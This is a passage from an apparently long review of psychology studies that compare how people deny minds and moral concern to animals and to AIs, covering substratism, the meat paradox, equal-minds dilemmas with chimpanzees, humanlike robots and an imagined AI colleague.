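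The same concern with human status appears in research on dehumanization, the treatment of people as less than fully human. Caviola and colleagues point out that racists have called Black people apes and antisemites have called Jews rats. These comparisons take away moral standing only if people already think animals have little of it. Dhont and colleagues describe experiments in which emphasising how similar animals are to humans reduced prejudice against immigrants, whether or not participants liked hierarchy.

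People have used AIs much less than animals to justify ranking some humans below others. They do compare each other to robots, but usually to suggest that someone is cold or unthinking, not that they belong to an inferior group. If speciesism is related to racism because the low status of animals helps to justify the low status of some humans, we would not expect substratism to be related to racism in the same way. That would reflect a historical difference between animals and AIs, and people might still exclude both for some other common reason.

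### Threat may work the same way for different targets

Substratism most clearly resembles prejudice against humans in its link to perceived threat. Psychologists have long found that people dislike groups that seem to threaten their jobs, safety or values, and *Substratism* found a correlation between substratism and perceived threat from AI. Pauketat and Anthis had earlier found that threat barely predicted whether people excluded AIs from fairness, but this may be because they entered threat and substratism in their model at the same step. If threat makes people more substratist, and substratism then makes them exclude AIs, controlling for substratism would hide most of the effect of threat. Attitudes may also have changed, because Pauketat and Anthis collected their data before the release of ChatGPT and Americans reported feeling more threatened by AIs afterwards.

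The direction of causation is unclear. People who feel threatened by AIs may come to value them less, or people who already dislike AIs may be quicker to see them as dangerous. The same is true of interaction with AI. Interaction may reduce bias, as contact often does between human groups, or people with little bias may be more willing to talk to a chatbot.

Threat could cause both substratism and prejudice against humans without making the two correlate. A translator might resent chatbots for taking her work, and a builder might resent migrant labourers for the same reason. Both are reacting to competition, but the translator may have nothing against migrants and the builder may enjoy using chatbots. Their survey answers would not show that the two prejudices had a common cause.

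This explanation works less well for animals. Dhont and colleagues argue that people do not see animals as political or economic rivals, and that the threat comes from the humans who defend them. In their British and American samples, people who saw vegetarianism as a threat tended to be more speciesist, with correlations of .37 and .42. AIs can seem threatening themselves, so fear of competition may help explain why some people exclude them from moral concern, but it is unlikely to be a cause that substratism shares with speciesism.

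## Mind attribution: does doubt about minds explain both exclusions?

Doubt about minds could explain much of why people rank AIs below humans, but less of why they rank animals below humans. People rate ChatGPT as no more able to feel than a rock, whereas they accept that animals can feel, and most still eat them. People's doubt about animal minds also results partly from how they treat animals. Researchers have hardly tested whether the same individuals doubt both kinds of mind.

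### How people rate minds

The usual method of measuring mind attribution comes from a 2007 survey by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. People rated the mental capacities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and their answers varied along two dimensions, experience and agency. A social robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about as low as a dead person on experience.

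Ladak, Wilks, Loughnan and Anthis used a short version of this method in the same paper. Participants answered two questions for each measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Questions about the entity |
|---|---|
| Agency | How far can it plan and work toward goals? How far can it exercise self-control? |
| Experience | How far can it feel physical or emotional pain? How far can it feel physical or emotional pleasure? |
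| Moral patiency | How wrong would it be to harm it? How far does it deserve moral concern? |
| Moral agency | How wrong would it be for it to harm a person? How far would it deserve the blame for a bad outcome? |

Moral patiency is the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, so it is close to what other researchers call moral consideration.

### Where animals and AIs fall

The 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities drawn at random from 14 AIs and 12 other entities. The table shows average scores.

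| Measure | Lowest entity | Range of the 14 AIs | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4 (rock) | 22 (Jennie) to 39 (Cicero) | 94 |
| Experience | 4 (plate) | 5 (Roomba) to 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral patiency | 12 (rock) | 18 (Roomba) to 36 (Jennie) | 95 |
| Moral agency | 9 (plate) | 23 (Roomba) to 55 (Tesla car) | 94 |

Animals scored far above AIs on experience. Even Jennie, a robot puppy that comforts people, scored well below the ant, the lowest-scoring animal. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock or a hard drive. The researchers describe the experience scores as moderate to very high for animals and very low to low for AIs.

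The two groups overlapped on agency. Participants rated the AIs above inanimate objects and below ants, but they also rated chickens below ants, and five of the AIs did not differ significantly from a chicken. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, did not differ significantly from a toddler either. Participants showed very high moral concern for toddlers, so a lack of agency can't be the main reason they showed so little for Cicero.

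People can also hold a machine responsible without caring much about it. The self-driving Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee on moral agency, but below an ant on moral patiency.

### How closely concern follows perceived mind

Entities with more perceived mind generally received more moral concern. For the AIs, the researchers' regression gives

moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

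so ten extra points of experience go with about four extra points of moral patiency, twice as many as ten extra points of agency. The equation predicts 29 for Jennie, whose actual score was 36, so people seem to have other reasons for caring about a robot puppy. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all have physical bodies.

Differences in perceived mind are large enough to account for most of the gap in concern between AIs and humans. Jennie scored 80 points below an adult human on experience, 72 points below on agency and 59 points below on moral patiency. In a second regression, which covered all 26 entities, the coefficients for the non-AIs were 0.43 for experience and 0.13 for agency. With those, the differences in mind predict a gap in moral patiency of

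80 × 0.43 + 72 × 0.13 ≈ 44 points

or about three-quarters of the real one. The coefficients for AIs were higher (0.52 and 0.25) and predict the whole gap, but using them this way assumes that they hold far above any score that an AI received.

By the same reasoning, doubt about minds explains less of the exclusion of animals, because people doubt animals' experience much less than AI's. Perceived mind is also not the only basis for moral concern. Participants attributed almost no mind to a river but high moral patiency, perhaps because its description mentioned fresh water and ecosystems.

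These regressions cannot show that doubt lowers concern, because people who already care about a robot may attribute more feeling to it. Experiments can test this, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four, with 2,702 participants in total. The researchers described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased both the mind people attributed to it and their moral consideration for AIs in general, and did so more than describing it as autonomous. Beliefs about feeling therefore affect concern for AI, but only experiments that hold mental capacities equal can show how much of the gap in concern would remain without the doubt.

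People also seem to look for feeling when they decide whether a machine has a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot. People who rated its emotional capacities higher were more likely to say it had a mind. Ratings of its social and moral abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not significantly predict the answer.

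### Which features of an AI raise concern

Jennie looks like a puppy, responds to touch and is meant to keep people company, and its high score could come from any of these features. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) separated such features with a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find out which attributes of a product matter to buyers.

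The 1,163 American participants each compared 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and chose the one in each pair that would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw the beings described by seven of 11 features, such as how far the being expresses emotions. The level of each feature (in most cases "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent") varied at random, so beings that expressed emotions to a great extent were on average no more intelligent, cooperative or human-like than beings that expressed none. If participants chose the emotionally expressive beings more often, the emotional expression must be the reason.

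Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to choose a being that expressed emotions to a great extent than one that expressed none. Since they had to pick one being from each pair, the average rate was 50 percent. The published effects therefore imply that they chose beings that expressed no emotions about 39 percent of the time, those that expressed them to some extent about 49 percent, and those that expressed them to a great extent about 61 percent.

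| Feature | Effect of the highest level (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Provides companionship, compared with other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
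| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligent to a great extent, compared with somewhat | 8.4 |

All 11 features made harm seem more wrong. Damage avoidance had a smaller effect than moral judgment or cooperation, which we would not expect if concern depended only on whether an AI can suffer. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening, and so reserve the most concern for those that show good intentions. They think the effect of a human-like body may reflect a bias toward human appearance, because the descriptions also varied several signs of mind. A robot-like body raised the rate by only 6.6 points. Such a bias would fit the idea that people favour their own kind.

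The experiment is less informative about mind attribution itself. The researchers described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, rather than feelings, because some people think AIs cannot have feelings. A participant who chose the more expressive being may have inferred that it could feel, or may have found it more likeable. Participants also had to choose even if they thought harming either being would be fine. The effects therefore show what makes one AI matter more to people than another, but not whether people think any of them matters much.

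### People deny minds to the animals they eat

With animals, low concern can also cause doubt about minds. Most people like animals but eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. People can reduce the discomfort of this conflict by deciding that the animals they eat cannot think or feel very much.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, tested this with students at an Australian university. In the most direct of their three studies, 120 students each rated the mental capacities of either a cow or a sheep from 1 to 7. Later, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, they wrote an essay on how meat from the other animal reaches the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat and the rest expected to taste an apple. Before tasting anything, all the students rated the animal they had written about.

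The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected to eat meat, but barely changed (4.40 to 4.38) among those who had written the same essay and expected to eat an apple. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less negative emotion (r = −.19), as we would expect if denying minds relieves discomfort.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the other two studies with 959 meat-eaters. In one of them, participants rated an animal that would go on grazing and another that was going to slaughter. The average rating fell from 4.81 to 4.66, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Participants always rated the grazing animal first, so some of the fall might come from rating a second animal, but the stable ratings in the apple group make this less likely. *Anti Robot Speciesism* cites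 a similar result for kangaroos, which people saw as less able to suffer when they were labelled as food animals.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), participants ate dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef lowered their ratings of the cow's mind only indirectly, which suggests that people may first decide that the cow matters less and then adjust their view of its mind.

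Falls of 0.15 to 0.28 points on a seven-point scale are far too small to explain why people rank animals below humans, but these experiments measure only changes over a few minutes. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated discomfort over a lifetime may lead to a fixed view of farm animals, especially among people such as butchers, who regularly see animals harmed. If so, part of the association between low perceived mind and low concern arises because excluding animals leads people to doubt their minds.

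### Do people have a similar motive with AI?

The evidence for a similar motive with AI is mostly argument by analogy. *Anti Robot Speciesism* proposes that people who use very human-like robots for unpleasant jobs may deny them human traits to avoid discomfort. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems could matter morally, argues that people with a stake in a system that subjugates nonhumans may come to see those nonhumans as lesser. Economic dependence on chatbots might therefore lead people to underestimate some digital minds, although it might lead them to overestimate the minds of digital companions.

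For now, this motive would have little effect on how people see AI. Meat-eaters feel torn because they believe that cows can suffer. Someone who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing has no reason to feel uncomfortable about overworking it, and already attributes almost no mind to it. Participants gave Roomba an average experience score of about 5 out of 100, so at most about one in ten can have given it 50 or higher.

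That could change if more people come to believe AIs can feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites a national survey in which 10 percent of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20 percent thought at least some existing AIs were. It also cites an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three of its replies.

Researchers could test for the motive by adapting the roast beef experiment. Participants would rate a companion chatbot's capacity to feel, learn that their next task was either to insult it until it pleaded with them to stop or to have a neutral conversation with it, and then rate it again. If ratings fell further among those who expected to insult it, they would be denying its mind for much the same reason that meat-eaters deny a cow's.

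People may already doubt AI minds because they want humans to be special. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites research on an "AI effect", in which people try to set humans apart from advanced AIs that share human attributes. The same motive might lead people to play down the minds of chimpanzees, so unlike the wish to eat meat without guilt, it could be a shared cause of doubt about animals and machines.

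### Differences between entities and between people

A link between perceived mind and moral concern can mean that entities that seem to have more mind receive more concern, or that people who see more mind in the world show more concern. Jacobs and colleagues calculated both correlations from the same data, in which each participant rated eight of 32 animals.

| Perceived mind correlated with | Across the 32 animals | Across the 959 people |
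|---|---|---|
| How wrong it is to eat the animal | .83 | .24 |
| Feeling bad about eating it | .80 | .25 |
| Willingness to eat it | −.45 | −.06 |

For the first column, the researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each animal and compared the animals. For the second, they averaged each person's ratings of eight animals and compared the people. Perceived mind explains about 69 percent of the variance in moral concern between animals, but only about 6 percent between people. People's belief that a dog is more intelligent than a prawn is therefore a good guide to which one they would refuse to eat, but a person's overall opinion of animal minds only weakly predicts how wrong that person thinks it is to eat animals.

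Some of the difference between the columns is statistical. About 240 people rated each animal, so differences between raters largely cancel out in each animal's average. Each person's average comes from only eight animals, and one person may have rated gorillas and dolphins while another rated snails and houseflies. However, a habit of choosing high numbers can raise the correlation across people, but not the one across animals. The choice of animals matters too. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study of mostly mammals and birds that found no association between perceived mind and willingness to eat an animal.

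Neither kind of correlation shows whether a person who attributes minds to chickens also attributes them to chatbots, and nor does the fact that chickens outrank chatbots. Research on anthropomorphism gives some reason to expect a weak relationship. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley reported in *Who Sees Human?* that people differ consistently in their tendency to anthropomorphise and that these differences predict how much moral care they show. But their questionnaire has two dimensions, one for animals and one for everything else, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). If a single tendency to see minds explained all the answers, one dimension would be enough. The two dimensions can still correlate, so a partial link is still possible.

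Researchers could use the study of 26 entities to test directly whether people who see less experience in animals also see less in AIs, because most participants rated both and the data are public. The study's own regressions test whether concern for an entity follows the mind that people see in it. The direct test would average each person's experience ratings for animals and for AIs, then correlate the two averages. Ratings of rocks and plates would serve as a check on response habits, since a person who gives a plate 20 out of 100 for pain probably gives higher ratings in general.

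A correlation near zero would be hard to interpret, because people may hardly disagree about whether ChatGPT can feel. The companion chatbot Replika, the humanoid robot Sophia and Jennie would make a better test, because they had the highest experience scores of the AIs, so people could disagree more about them.

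## When animals and machines are described as having human-level minds

Most people put humans first even when researchers describe an animal as having a mind equal to or better than a human's, so doubt about animals' minds cannot be the whole reason people rank them below humans. Nobody has shown the same for machines, because few participants believe a machine could have such a mind.

### How the design works

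In an equal-minds experiment, researchers describe a human and a nonhuman with the same mental capacities and ask which should get priority. If people normally favour humans only because they think humans have greater mental capacities, they should treat the two alike. If they still favour the human, they must have some other reason, such as a preference for their own species.

This reasoning depends on participants accepting the description. Suppose the preference for the human, *G*, has two parts:

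*G* = *b* × *d* + *f*

Here *d* is the difference in mind that participants still see after reading the description, *b* is the moral weight they give to each point of that difference, and *f* is how much they favour humans for other reasons. If participants accept that the minds are equal, *d* is zero and any remaining preference for humans is *f*. If they don't, *G* can be large even when *f* is zero. Researchers therefore need to measure *d* as well as tell participants that the minds are equal.

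### Saving a human or a chimpanzee

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six studies of this kind in the United States. They recruited 2,217 people and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed their checks.

In one study, 250 participants read about real research on the abilities of chimpanzees. They then read about scientists who had brought together chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans to see how they solved puzzles. Individuals with lower mental capacities acted mostly on impulse and were not self-aware. Those with higher capacities had some language, made basic plans, and had feelings such as grief and guilt. Participants also read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally.

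Participants then imagined that two of these individuals had a lethal disease, with medicine for only one. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely save one) to 7 (definitely save the other), where 4 meant that both choices were equally right.

| Mental capacities | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher, chimpanzee lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
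| Both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Mental capacity made some difference. When the human had higher capacities and the chimpanzee lower, the average answer was 1.72, which is 2.28 points from the neutral midpoint. Giving the chimpanzee higher capacities too reduced this distance by about 14 percent, to 1.95 points. The scale probably understates the effect, because someone who answers 1 when both have higher capacities cannot express a stronger preference for the human when the chimpanzee's capacities are lower.

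These humans and chimpanzees all had less than ordinary human abilities, so people might still value an animal equally if it could think like a typical adult. In another study, 253 participants read about technologies that might one day enhance chimpanzees to the human level or beyond. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal minds, 70.0 percent put the human first. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53.3 percent still chose the human and 28.9 percent chose the chimpanzee. The average preference for the human was about 25 percent weaker when their minds were equal than when the human's mind was better.

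People also applied different standards to chimpanzees and humans. In the first study, 48.0 percent would save a chimpanzee with higher capacities over one with lower capacities, but only 32.4 percent made the same distinction between two humans. Those who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale were more likely to rank chimpanzees by capacity, but were not more likely to rank humans that way. Caviola and colleagues therefore point out that part of the weight people give to minds may itself be speciesist.

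The dilemmas show whom people would save, but not how much less they value the other individual. Someone who values a human 1 percent more than a chimpanzee and someone who gives chimpanzees no weight could both answer 1. Participants may also have assumed that the human would live longer or had more relatives to grieve, and stating that the minds are equal does not rule out these assumptions.

### Loyalty to humans or belief in their superiority

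Some philosophers argue that moral status depends on the mind typical of a species, not on the individual's own mind. That would explain why people put a severely impaired human ahead of a gifted chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues tested this with 559 people and an imaginary extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans typically think as well as humans, and others read that Atlans typically have much more basic minds. The share who put humans first did not differ significantly between the two groups (55.1 and 60.2 percent). People seem to respond to the individual's mind and to its species, but not to how intelligent that species typically is.

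People might favor humans out of loyalty to their own group, as parents save their own child without thinking that other children matter less, or because they believe humans are worth more. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave 394 participants a story in which humans and chimpanzees of similar ability were trapped in a research facility, and a rescuer could bring food to only one group. Among those who read about a human rescuer, 79 percent said the rescuer should feed the humans, while 60 percent of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said it should feed the chimpanzees. If people believed only in loyalty, the two percentages should be about the same, and if they believed only in human superiority, most should have wanted the chimpanzee to feed the humans. The results fit neither prediction, so people seem to hold some of each view.

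The pattern was similar when the choice was between a human and an Atlan with equally advanced minds. About 56 percent of participants thought a human should save the human, and 40 percent thought an Atlan should save the Atlan. But when a human rescuer had to choose between two kinds of extraterrestrial, 95 percent said to flip a coin. Species mattered to participants mainly when one of the individuals was human or belonged to the rescuer's species.

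### Six experiments with humanlike robots

*Anti Robot Speciesism*, by the marketing researchers Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary, applies a similar idea to machines. In most of their six experiments, participants saw a picture of a real person, and the researchers told some participants that it showed a robot. The face was the same, so any difference in the answers must come from the label and description.

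| | Participants | What the researchers varied | Average ratings | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Whether a pictured person was a human or an advanced robot; others saw actual robots | Comfort: human 7.01, humanlike robot 5.67, actual robot 4.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 301 | The same, for an employee in a pharmacy | Comfort: human 9.11, humanlike robot 5.35, actual robot 3.92 | 1.52 |
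| 3 | 201 | Whether an employee in a health store was a human or a humanlike robot | Service: human 6.83, robot 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 200 | Whether a video argued that robots could or could not have conscious minds | Comfort in a store with a robot: could 5.11, could not 3.88 | about 0.45 |
| 5 | 610 | Whether an employee was a human, a robot, or a robot first presented as a human | Service: human 6.44, robot 5.67, revealed robot 5.53 | 0.30 |
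| 6 | 519 | Whether robots died in radioactive mines, wore out naturally, or neither | Moral concern: mines 35.3, wore out 49.5, neither 51.1 | 0.57 |

Ratings run from 0 to 10, or from 0 to 100 in the last experiment. The last column compares the human with the humanlike robot in experiments 1, 2, 3 and 5. It compares the two videos in experiment 4 and the mines with neither description in experiment 6.

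People consistently preferred the human, although the size of the gap varied a great deal. Participants who first rated the employee believing it was human lowered their ratings when they learned it was a robot. Their new ratings were about the same as the initial ratings from participants who had known from the start.

However, most of these ratings are about comfort and customer service. Someone may prefer a human pharmacist and still think that hurting the robot would be as wrong as hurting the human. Only the sixth experiment measured moral concern, and it did not compare the robot with a human, so none of the six shows how much less moral concern people have for a humanlike robot than for a human.

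### Do people deny robots a mind because they are not biological?

De Freitas and his co-authors argue that people deny these robots human attributes because robots are not biological. In the pharmacy experiment, participants gave the human 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the robot 1.68. In the health store experiment, they rated how much the employee was a living organism, giving the human an average of 7.62 and the robot 0.95. Participants who saw the employee as more alive attributed more consciousness, soul, empathy and sense of meaning to it, and expected better service. After the researchers controlled for these ratings, calling the employee a human or a robot no longer made a difference.

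This analysis is weak evidence that biology explains the label's effect. Asking whether something is a living organism is nearly the same as asking whether it is a robot, so controlling for the answer would remove most of the effect whether or not biology was the reason. Researchers could test the claim more directly by describing two robots that behave identically, one built from silicon and the other grown from living tissue. If biology matters, people should attribute more consciousness to the living one.

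Interviews conducted before the experiments give the claim some support. Most interviewees preferred humans to perfect robots, and many eventually gave biology as the reason. They said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is close to substratism in the strict sense. They also believed that living things have something robots lack, such as consciousness or a soul, but that is a belief about minds.

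The experiment with videos suggests that this belief affects people's attitudes to robots. Participants who watched a professor argue that robots could be conscious found the idea more believable than those who watched the opposite argument (6.36 against 3.02 out of 10), and they felt more comfortable about robot staff. But they had just written about why the video was probably right, so they may have wanted their answers to be consistent with that. Half of them chose to support an organisation that promotes humanlike robots, compared with 40 percent of the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

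Two days before the fifth experiment, participants completed a version of the Speciesism Scale in which De Freitas and his co-authors had replaced "animals" with "robots". Those with higher scores, about 65 percent of the sample, rated the robot 1.27 points below the human, while the rest rated the two about equally. De Freitas and his co-authors call this trait speciesism, but the reworded scale measures substratism, so the result doesn't show that people who are biased against animals are also biased against robots. The finding is also less secure because the scores didn't predict reactions to the robot that participants had first taken for a human.

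### Does denying a robot's mind ease discomfort?

De Freitas and his co-authors also argue that people deny minds to robots to feel better about using them for unpleasant work, just as meat-eaters play down the minds of cows. In their sixth experiment, which tested this, participants who read that robots died from working in radioactive mines rated the robots' ability to comprehend harm at 40.1 out of 100, compared with 47.2 among those who read nothing about work or death. Reading that the robots eventually wore out did not lower the ratings, so the thought of a robot dying was not enough to produce the effect.

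The drop in moral concern was larger, from 51.1 to 35.3. According to the researchers' analysis, lower ratings of the robots' ability to comprehend harm accounted for 4.2 points of this drop, or about a quarter. Most of the drop must have had other causes. For example, participants may have concluded that society regards robots sent to die in mines as expendable.

The experiment also did not measure discomfort. Participants had little reason to feel any, since they had not sent the robots to the mines and gained nothing from the mining, whereas the students in the roast beef experiment were about to eat the meat themselves. Another explanation is that participants reasonably guessed that a company building robots for deadly work might not give them the ability to contemplate their own existence. To rule this out, researchers could describe identical robots and vary only whether the participant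 profits from their work.

An experiment by Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis did offer people money for harming an AI. Caviola explained in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, that participants could earn five extra cents in each of three rounds by pressing a button that "harmed" a version of ChatGPT. The AI claimed to be conscious and begged them to stop. On average they pressed the button about 1.4 times out of three. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero both before and after the game, and the average rose slightly. We would expect the average to fall if people were playing down the AI's capacity to suffer to avoid guilt, but ratings so close to zero had almost no room to fall.

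Many participants said they did not think the AI could suffer but did not want to be the kind of person who would harm it. How people treat a machine is therefore an imperfect guide to how much of a mind they think it has.

### When participants reject the description

Disbelief is a much smaller problem in the chimpanzee studies than in the robot studies. In the first chimpanzee study, participants rated each individual's mental capacities before they reached the dilemmas. Caviola and colleagues excluded 46 of the 296 people they recruited, including 41 who rated chimpanzees' mental capacities at least 5 points out of 100 lower than those of humans at the same level. The pattern of results was the same when they instead excluded people who doubted that chimpanzees suffer as much, or excluded nobody. These checks are imperfect because people can repeat what they have just read without believing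 it.

Disbelief is a weaker explanation for choices in the dilemmas where the chimpanzee has the better mind. Suppose a participant reads about a human with a mental capacity of 30 and a chimpanzee with a capacity of 60, but discounts the chimpanzee's by a third. The chimpanzee still has 40 and should come first if only minds matter. Yet 66 percent of participants put the human first in such a case. Doubt would explain this only if most of them thought the chimpanzee had no advantage.

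The robot experiments mostly described behaviour. Participants read that the robots looked and moved like humans, passed as human in long conversations and could do everything that human employees do. The descriptions also called the robots "indistinguishable" from humans, in one experiment "both physically and mentally". But someone who thought the robot imitated humans perfectly and had no feelings could accept nearly everything in the description, including the word "indistinguishable", and still rate its consciousness at zero.

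Participants found the robot as easy to imagine as the human, and only five of the 301 people in the pharmacy experiment doubted that the pictured woman was a robot. These checks did not measure whether participants believed that the robot had a human mind, and their low ratings of its consciousness suggest that they did not.

The equation above gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, each point of perceived experience went with about 0.43 points of moral patiency on a scale from 0 to 100. The people who remained in the chimpanzee analysis saw a difference in mind of less than 5 points, so doubt could contribute only about

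5 × 0.43 ≈ 2 points

to their preference. In the pharmacy experiment the gap in consciousness and soul was equivalent to 69 points, and doubt could contribute about

69 × 0.43 ≈ 30 points

The questions differ too much to compare exactly, but the contrast is large. Doubt alone could produce a large gap in moral concern in the case of robots, while nearly all of the remaining preference in the case of chimpanzees must come from something else.

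### Even a copied brain does not convince people

People also resist outright statements that a machine has feelings, so making such statements may not solve the problem. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Ladak and Caviola, describes five experiments with 3,455 participants. In the main experiment, about 1,000 American adults imagined a colleague in the year 2100 called Emma, who turns out to be an AI. They rated how far Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human had real feelings. The table follows Caviola's account in the interview. Each description includes everything in the rows above it, except that the last Emma began life as a human and keeps her biological body.

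| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She seems human in a one-hour video call | Slightly above ChatGPT, far below an ant |
| All experts agree that she has real feelings | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| The participant has talked to her daily for a year and feels close to her | Still below an ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below an ant |
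| She has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human's | About the same as an ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons gradually replaced with chips | Above an ant, but closer to it than to a chimpanzee |

Every addition raised the average, so people did respond to the evidence. But Emma still ranked below an insect even after a unanimous verdict from experts, whereas a paragraph of text persuaded most participants that a chimpanzee's mind equalled a human's. The comparison is not quite fair, because people already believe that chimpanzees have feelings and only had to accept that some are cleverer than they thought. By contrast, Caviola says that only about 23 percent of the public think AI consciousness is possible even in principle.

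This affects how we should read other studies that describe AIs as sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes that people grant more moral consideration to AIs with subjective experience than to AIs in general, but that the increase is smaller than one might expect. Substratism could explain the small increase, but so could participants' doubt that the AIs had subjective experience.

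Participants disagreed more than the average ratings suggest. Many rated the more advanced versions of Emma very low, and many others rated them very high. Researchers could ask those who gave high ratings whether they would save Emma or a biological human. If they still chose the human, doubt about Emma's mind could not be the reason. However, these people are probably more sympathetic to AI than average, so their answers might understate how much others favour humans. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) suggests that public attitudes may shift as AIs become better at human-like interaction, so larger groups of believers may become available to study.

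### One preference for humans or two biases?

A single preference for humans does not explain how people treat everything else, because participants treated nonhumans with similar minds differently. In the study with 559 participants, 85.3 percent put humans ahead of monkeys, while 60.2 percent put humans ahead of extraterrestrials whose species had similarly basic minds.

Caviola and colleagues followed this up with 249 people. About 82 percent put a human ahead of a monkey, and 63 percent put a human ahead of an Atlan. When the only way to help the human was to harm the other being, 57 percent would harm the monkey and 35 percent the Atlan. Participants rated the typical monkey and the typical Atlan as similar in mental capacity and in likeness to humans, but saw the monkey as much more of an animal. The researchers suggest that people have a bias specifically against animals, in addition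 to their preference for humans. They consider this tentative, partly because clever monkeys may be harder to imagine than clever extraterrestrials.

Most people put humans ahead of Atlans. Because Atlans are neither human nor animals from Earth, this preference could also apply to machines, which a bias against animals as such could not. This is the best evidence in these studies for a preference that might disadvantage both animals and AIs. But Atlans are presumably living creatures, and no comparable experiment has shown that people favour humans over machines whose minds they accept as equal.

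People refused to believe that Emma, an imaginary machine, had feelings. The Atlans are also imaginary, yet participants rated a typical Atlan's mental capacities about as high as a monkey's simply because the text described them that way. Unfamiliarity therefore seems an unlikely reason for the disbelief about Emma. People seem to object specifically to the idea that a machine can feel, which would also help explain why those who score high on substratism put animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas.

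Together, the experiments fit a general preference for humans, plus a separate bias against animals and a separate doubt about machine minds. The general preference is well supported for animals but only a plausible guess for machines. It is also unclear whether the same people show this preference strongly in both cases, because the animal and robot experiments used different participants.

To test whether people only prefer humans or also have separate biases against animals and machines, researchers could ask each participant to choose between a human and each of three beings with equal minds: a chimpanzee, a living extraterrestrial and an artificial extraterrestrial. They would also ask how much participants think each being can feel. If only a preference for humans mattered, participants who believed the descriptions would choose the human equally often in all three comparisons. If there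 were also separate biases, participants would choose the chimpanzee and the artificial extraterrestrial less often than the living extraterrestrial, and those biased against the chimpanzee might not be those biased against the machine.

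## Experiments that try to change attitudes to animals and to AI

Researchers have tried to raise concern for animals and for AIs with the same methods, but nobody has shown that adults who come to care more about animals also come to care more about AIs. Asking people to imagine the life of a farmed pig or an artificial worker had no overall effect on their moral attitudes. A chatbot that argued for the moral worth of chimpanzees or digital humans changed attitudes more, especially toward digital humans, though some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

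### What changing an attitude can show

An experiment can test a proposed common cause directly by changing it. If a preference for humans lowers concern for both pigs and chatbots, a treatment that weakens this preference should raise concern for both. If it raised concern only for pigs, something else would probably be holding back concern for chatbots.

If an experiment changes people's concern for one kind of being but not for another, the two attitudes may still have a common cause. For example, a film about how clever pigs are might raise concern for pigs but not for chatbots, even if a preference for humans affects both, because the film doesn't change that preference. Concern for chatbots should rise only if the film changes something that affects both attitudes, or if caring about pigs itself leads people to care about chatbots. A rise would therefore be evidence that the two attitudes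 are connected.

If the same method changes attitudes to both animals and AI, that is also weak evidence that the attitudes share a psychological basis. A persuasive speaker might change people's minds about animals, AI and property taxes even if the three opinions are unrelated.

### Imagining the life of a pig or an artificial worker

The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that moral circles grew over history partly because people took the perspective of others. In experiments, encouraging people to do this can improve their attitudes to human groups, such as ethnic minorities and the elderly. Ladak and colleagues tested whether doing so also improves attitudes to animals and AIs.

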